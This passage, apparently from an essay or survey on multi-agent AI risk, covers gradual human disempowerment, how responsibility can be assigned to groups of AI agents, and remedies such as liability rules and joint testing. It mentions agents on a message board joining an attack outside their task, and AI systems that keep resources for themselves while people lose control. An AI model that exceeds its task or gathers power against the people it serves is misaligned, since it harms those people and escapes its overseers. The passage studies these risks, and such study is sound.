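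Most of Mohseni's results treat all AI systems as a single party, so they depend on how unified those systems are. If agents serve different principals, people might get better terms by making them compete. But in a version of the model where many kinds of AI compete, those that keep more resources for themselves spread faster, and those that care about people survive only if someone reliably penalizes the others.

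Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. The scenarios show a society sliding toward catastrophe with no real opposition, whereas people have often organized to resist or redirect new technologies. Kulveit and colleagues do argue that resistance might fail, because AI surveillance could stop protests before they start and companies that hold back could lose to those that don't. But these arguments are weaker in the early stages, when employers and governments still need people. So a lot depends on whether people object while they still have leverage. Davidson is optimistic about this because a gradual problem gives people time to understand it.

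One can also doubt that losing power would be so bad. In a comment on Kulveit's forum post about the paper, Matthew Barnett compared humanity to the aristocracy, whose influence declined with the industrial revolution, which few people regret. The comparison fits the mild outcome better than the severe one. Kulveit and colleagues would regard even the mild outcome as an enormous loss, because people could no longer direct society's resources toward ends they had chosen. The loss would matter less if people could reverse it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) asks whether people could still restore their influence or would have lost every practical way to challenge or replace the systems they depend on.

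### Who answers for a group of agents

To challenge a decision, people usually need someone who has to answer for it. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Christian List compares AI systems with corporations. Both can pursue goals and cause serious harm without being human, and there may be no individual who did anything wrong. He and Philip Pettit think that a corporation can itself be responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options, and controls which one it takes. List tentatively argues that some AI systems could meet such conditions too.

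The discursive dilemma shows how such a gap in responsibility can arise. Suppose three AI agents decide whether to restart a chemical plant by voting separately on its valves, its alarm and its backup pump, all of which must work. If each agent doubts a different part, each part passes by two votes to one, and they restart a plant that all three believe is unsafe. If it explodes, every agent can say that it voted honestly. The fault lies in the procedure, and it may be reasonable to blame the company that adopted it.

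Pettit has used the case of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which sank in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. An official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but the courts didn't find any individual seriously enough at fault to punish.

A corporation at least has money to pay a fine, directors who can appear in court and procedures that a judge can order it to change. The agents on OpenAI's message board had no property, no representative and no common way of making decisions, and many had stopped running before anyone could question them. Even if some of them knew the attack was outside their task, that doesn't show that the group could have judged the matter or stopped itself.

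That case is still fairly simple, because one company started all the agents. Reid and colleagues warn that when agents from several organizations interact, a failure may be outside any single organization's controls, and that some risks are not the responsibility of any existing body.

Making companies pay for what their agents do is the most familiar remedy, but its effect depends heavily on how the law divides liability. Suppose agents from ten companies together cause $1,000,000 of damage, which any one company could have prevented by spending $200,000 on checks. If each company pays a tenth of the damage, it loses $100,000 and has no reason to pay for the checks, which is the problem Holmstrom's partners had. If each is liable for the full amount, the checks become worth paying for. However, each company might still wait for another to pay for them, and a small company might go bankrupt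 instead of paying for the damage.

List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can act as moral agents, or if somebody has accepted liability in advance. The second condition seems much easier to verify. It works well for a hospital that buys a team of agents, but not for a group that forms by accident on the open internet, because nobody would have known to accept liability for it.

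Another approach is to make loose groups more like corporations by requiring them to have a registered representative, money set aside for damages and a fixed way of making decisions. List and Pettit argue that holding groups responsible can encourage them to organize in ways that make them fit to be held responsible. The risk with AI agents is that the procedures that let a group answer for its actions would also help it pursue its goals, so a collective that is easier to sue may also be more powerful.

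It may be better to prevent groups that nobody intended from forming, or to notice them early. Hammond and colleagues recommend testing agents together, since developers mostly test them in isolation. Reid and colleagues see a need for standards that let agents identify themselves, because without them an investigator may not be able to tell whose agents took part. Kulveit and colleagues would also track slower changes, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, though they say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Kapoor and colleagues put more weight on resilience, the ability of a society to withstand harm. Resilience helps even when nobody can find out who caused the harm, but it doesn't give those responsible a reason to behave better.
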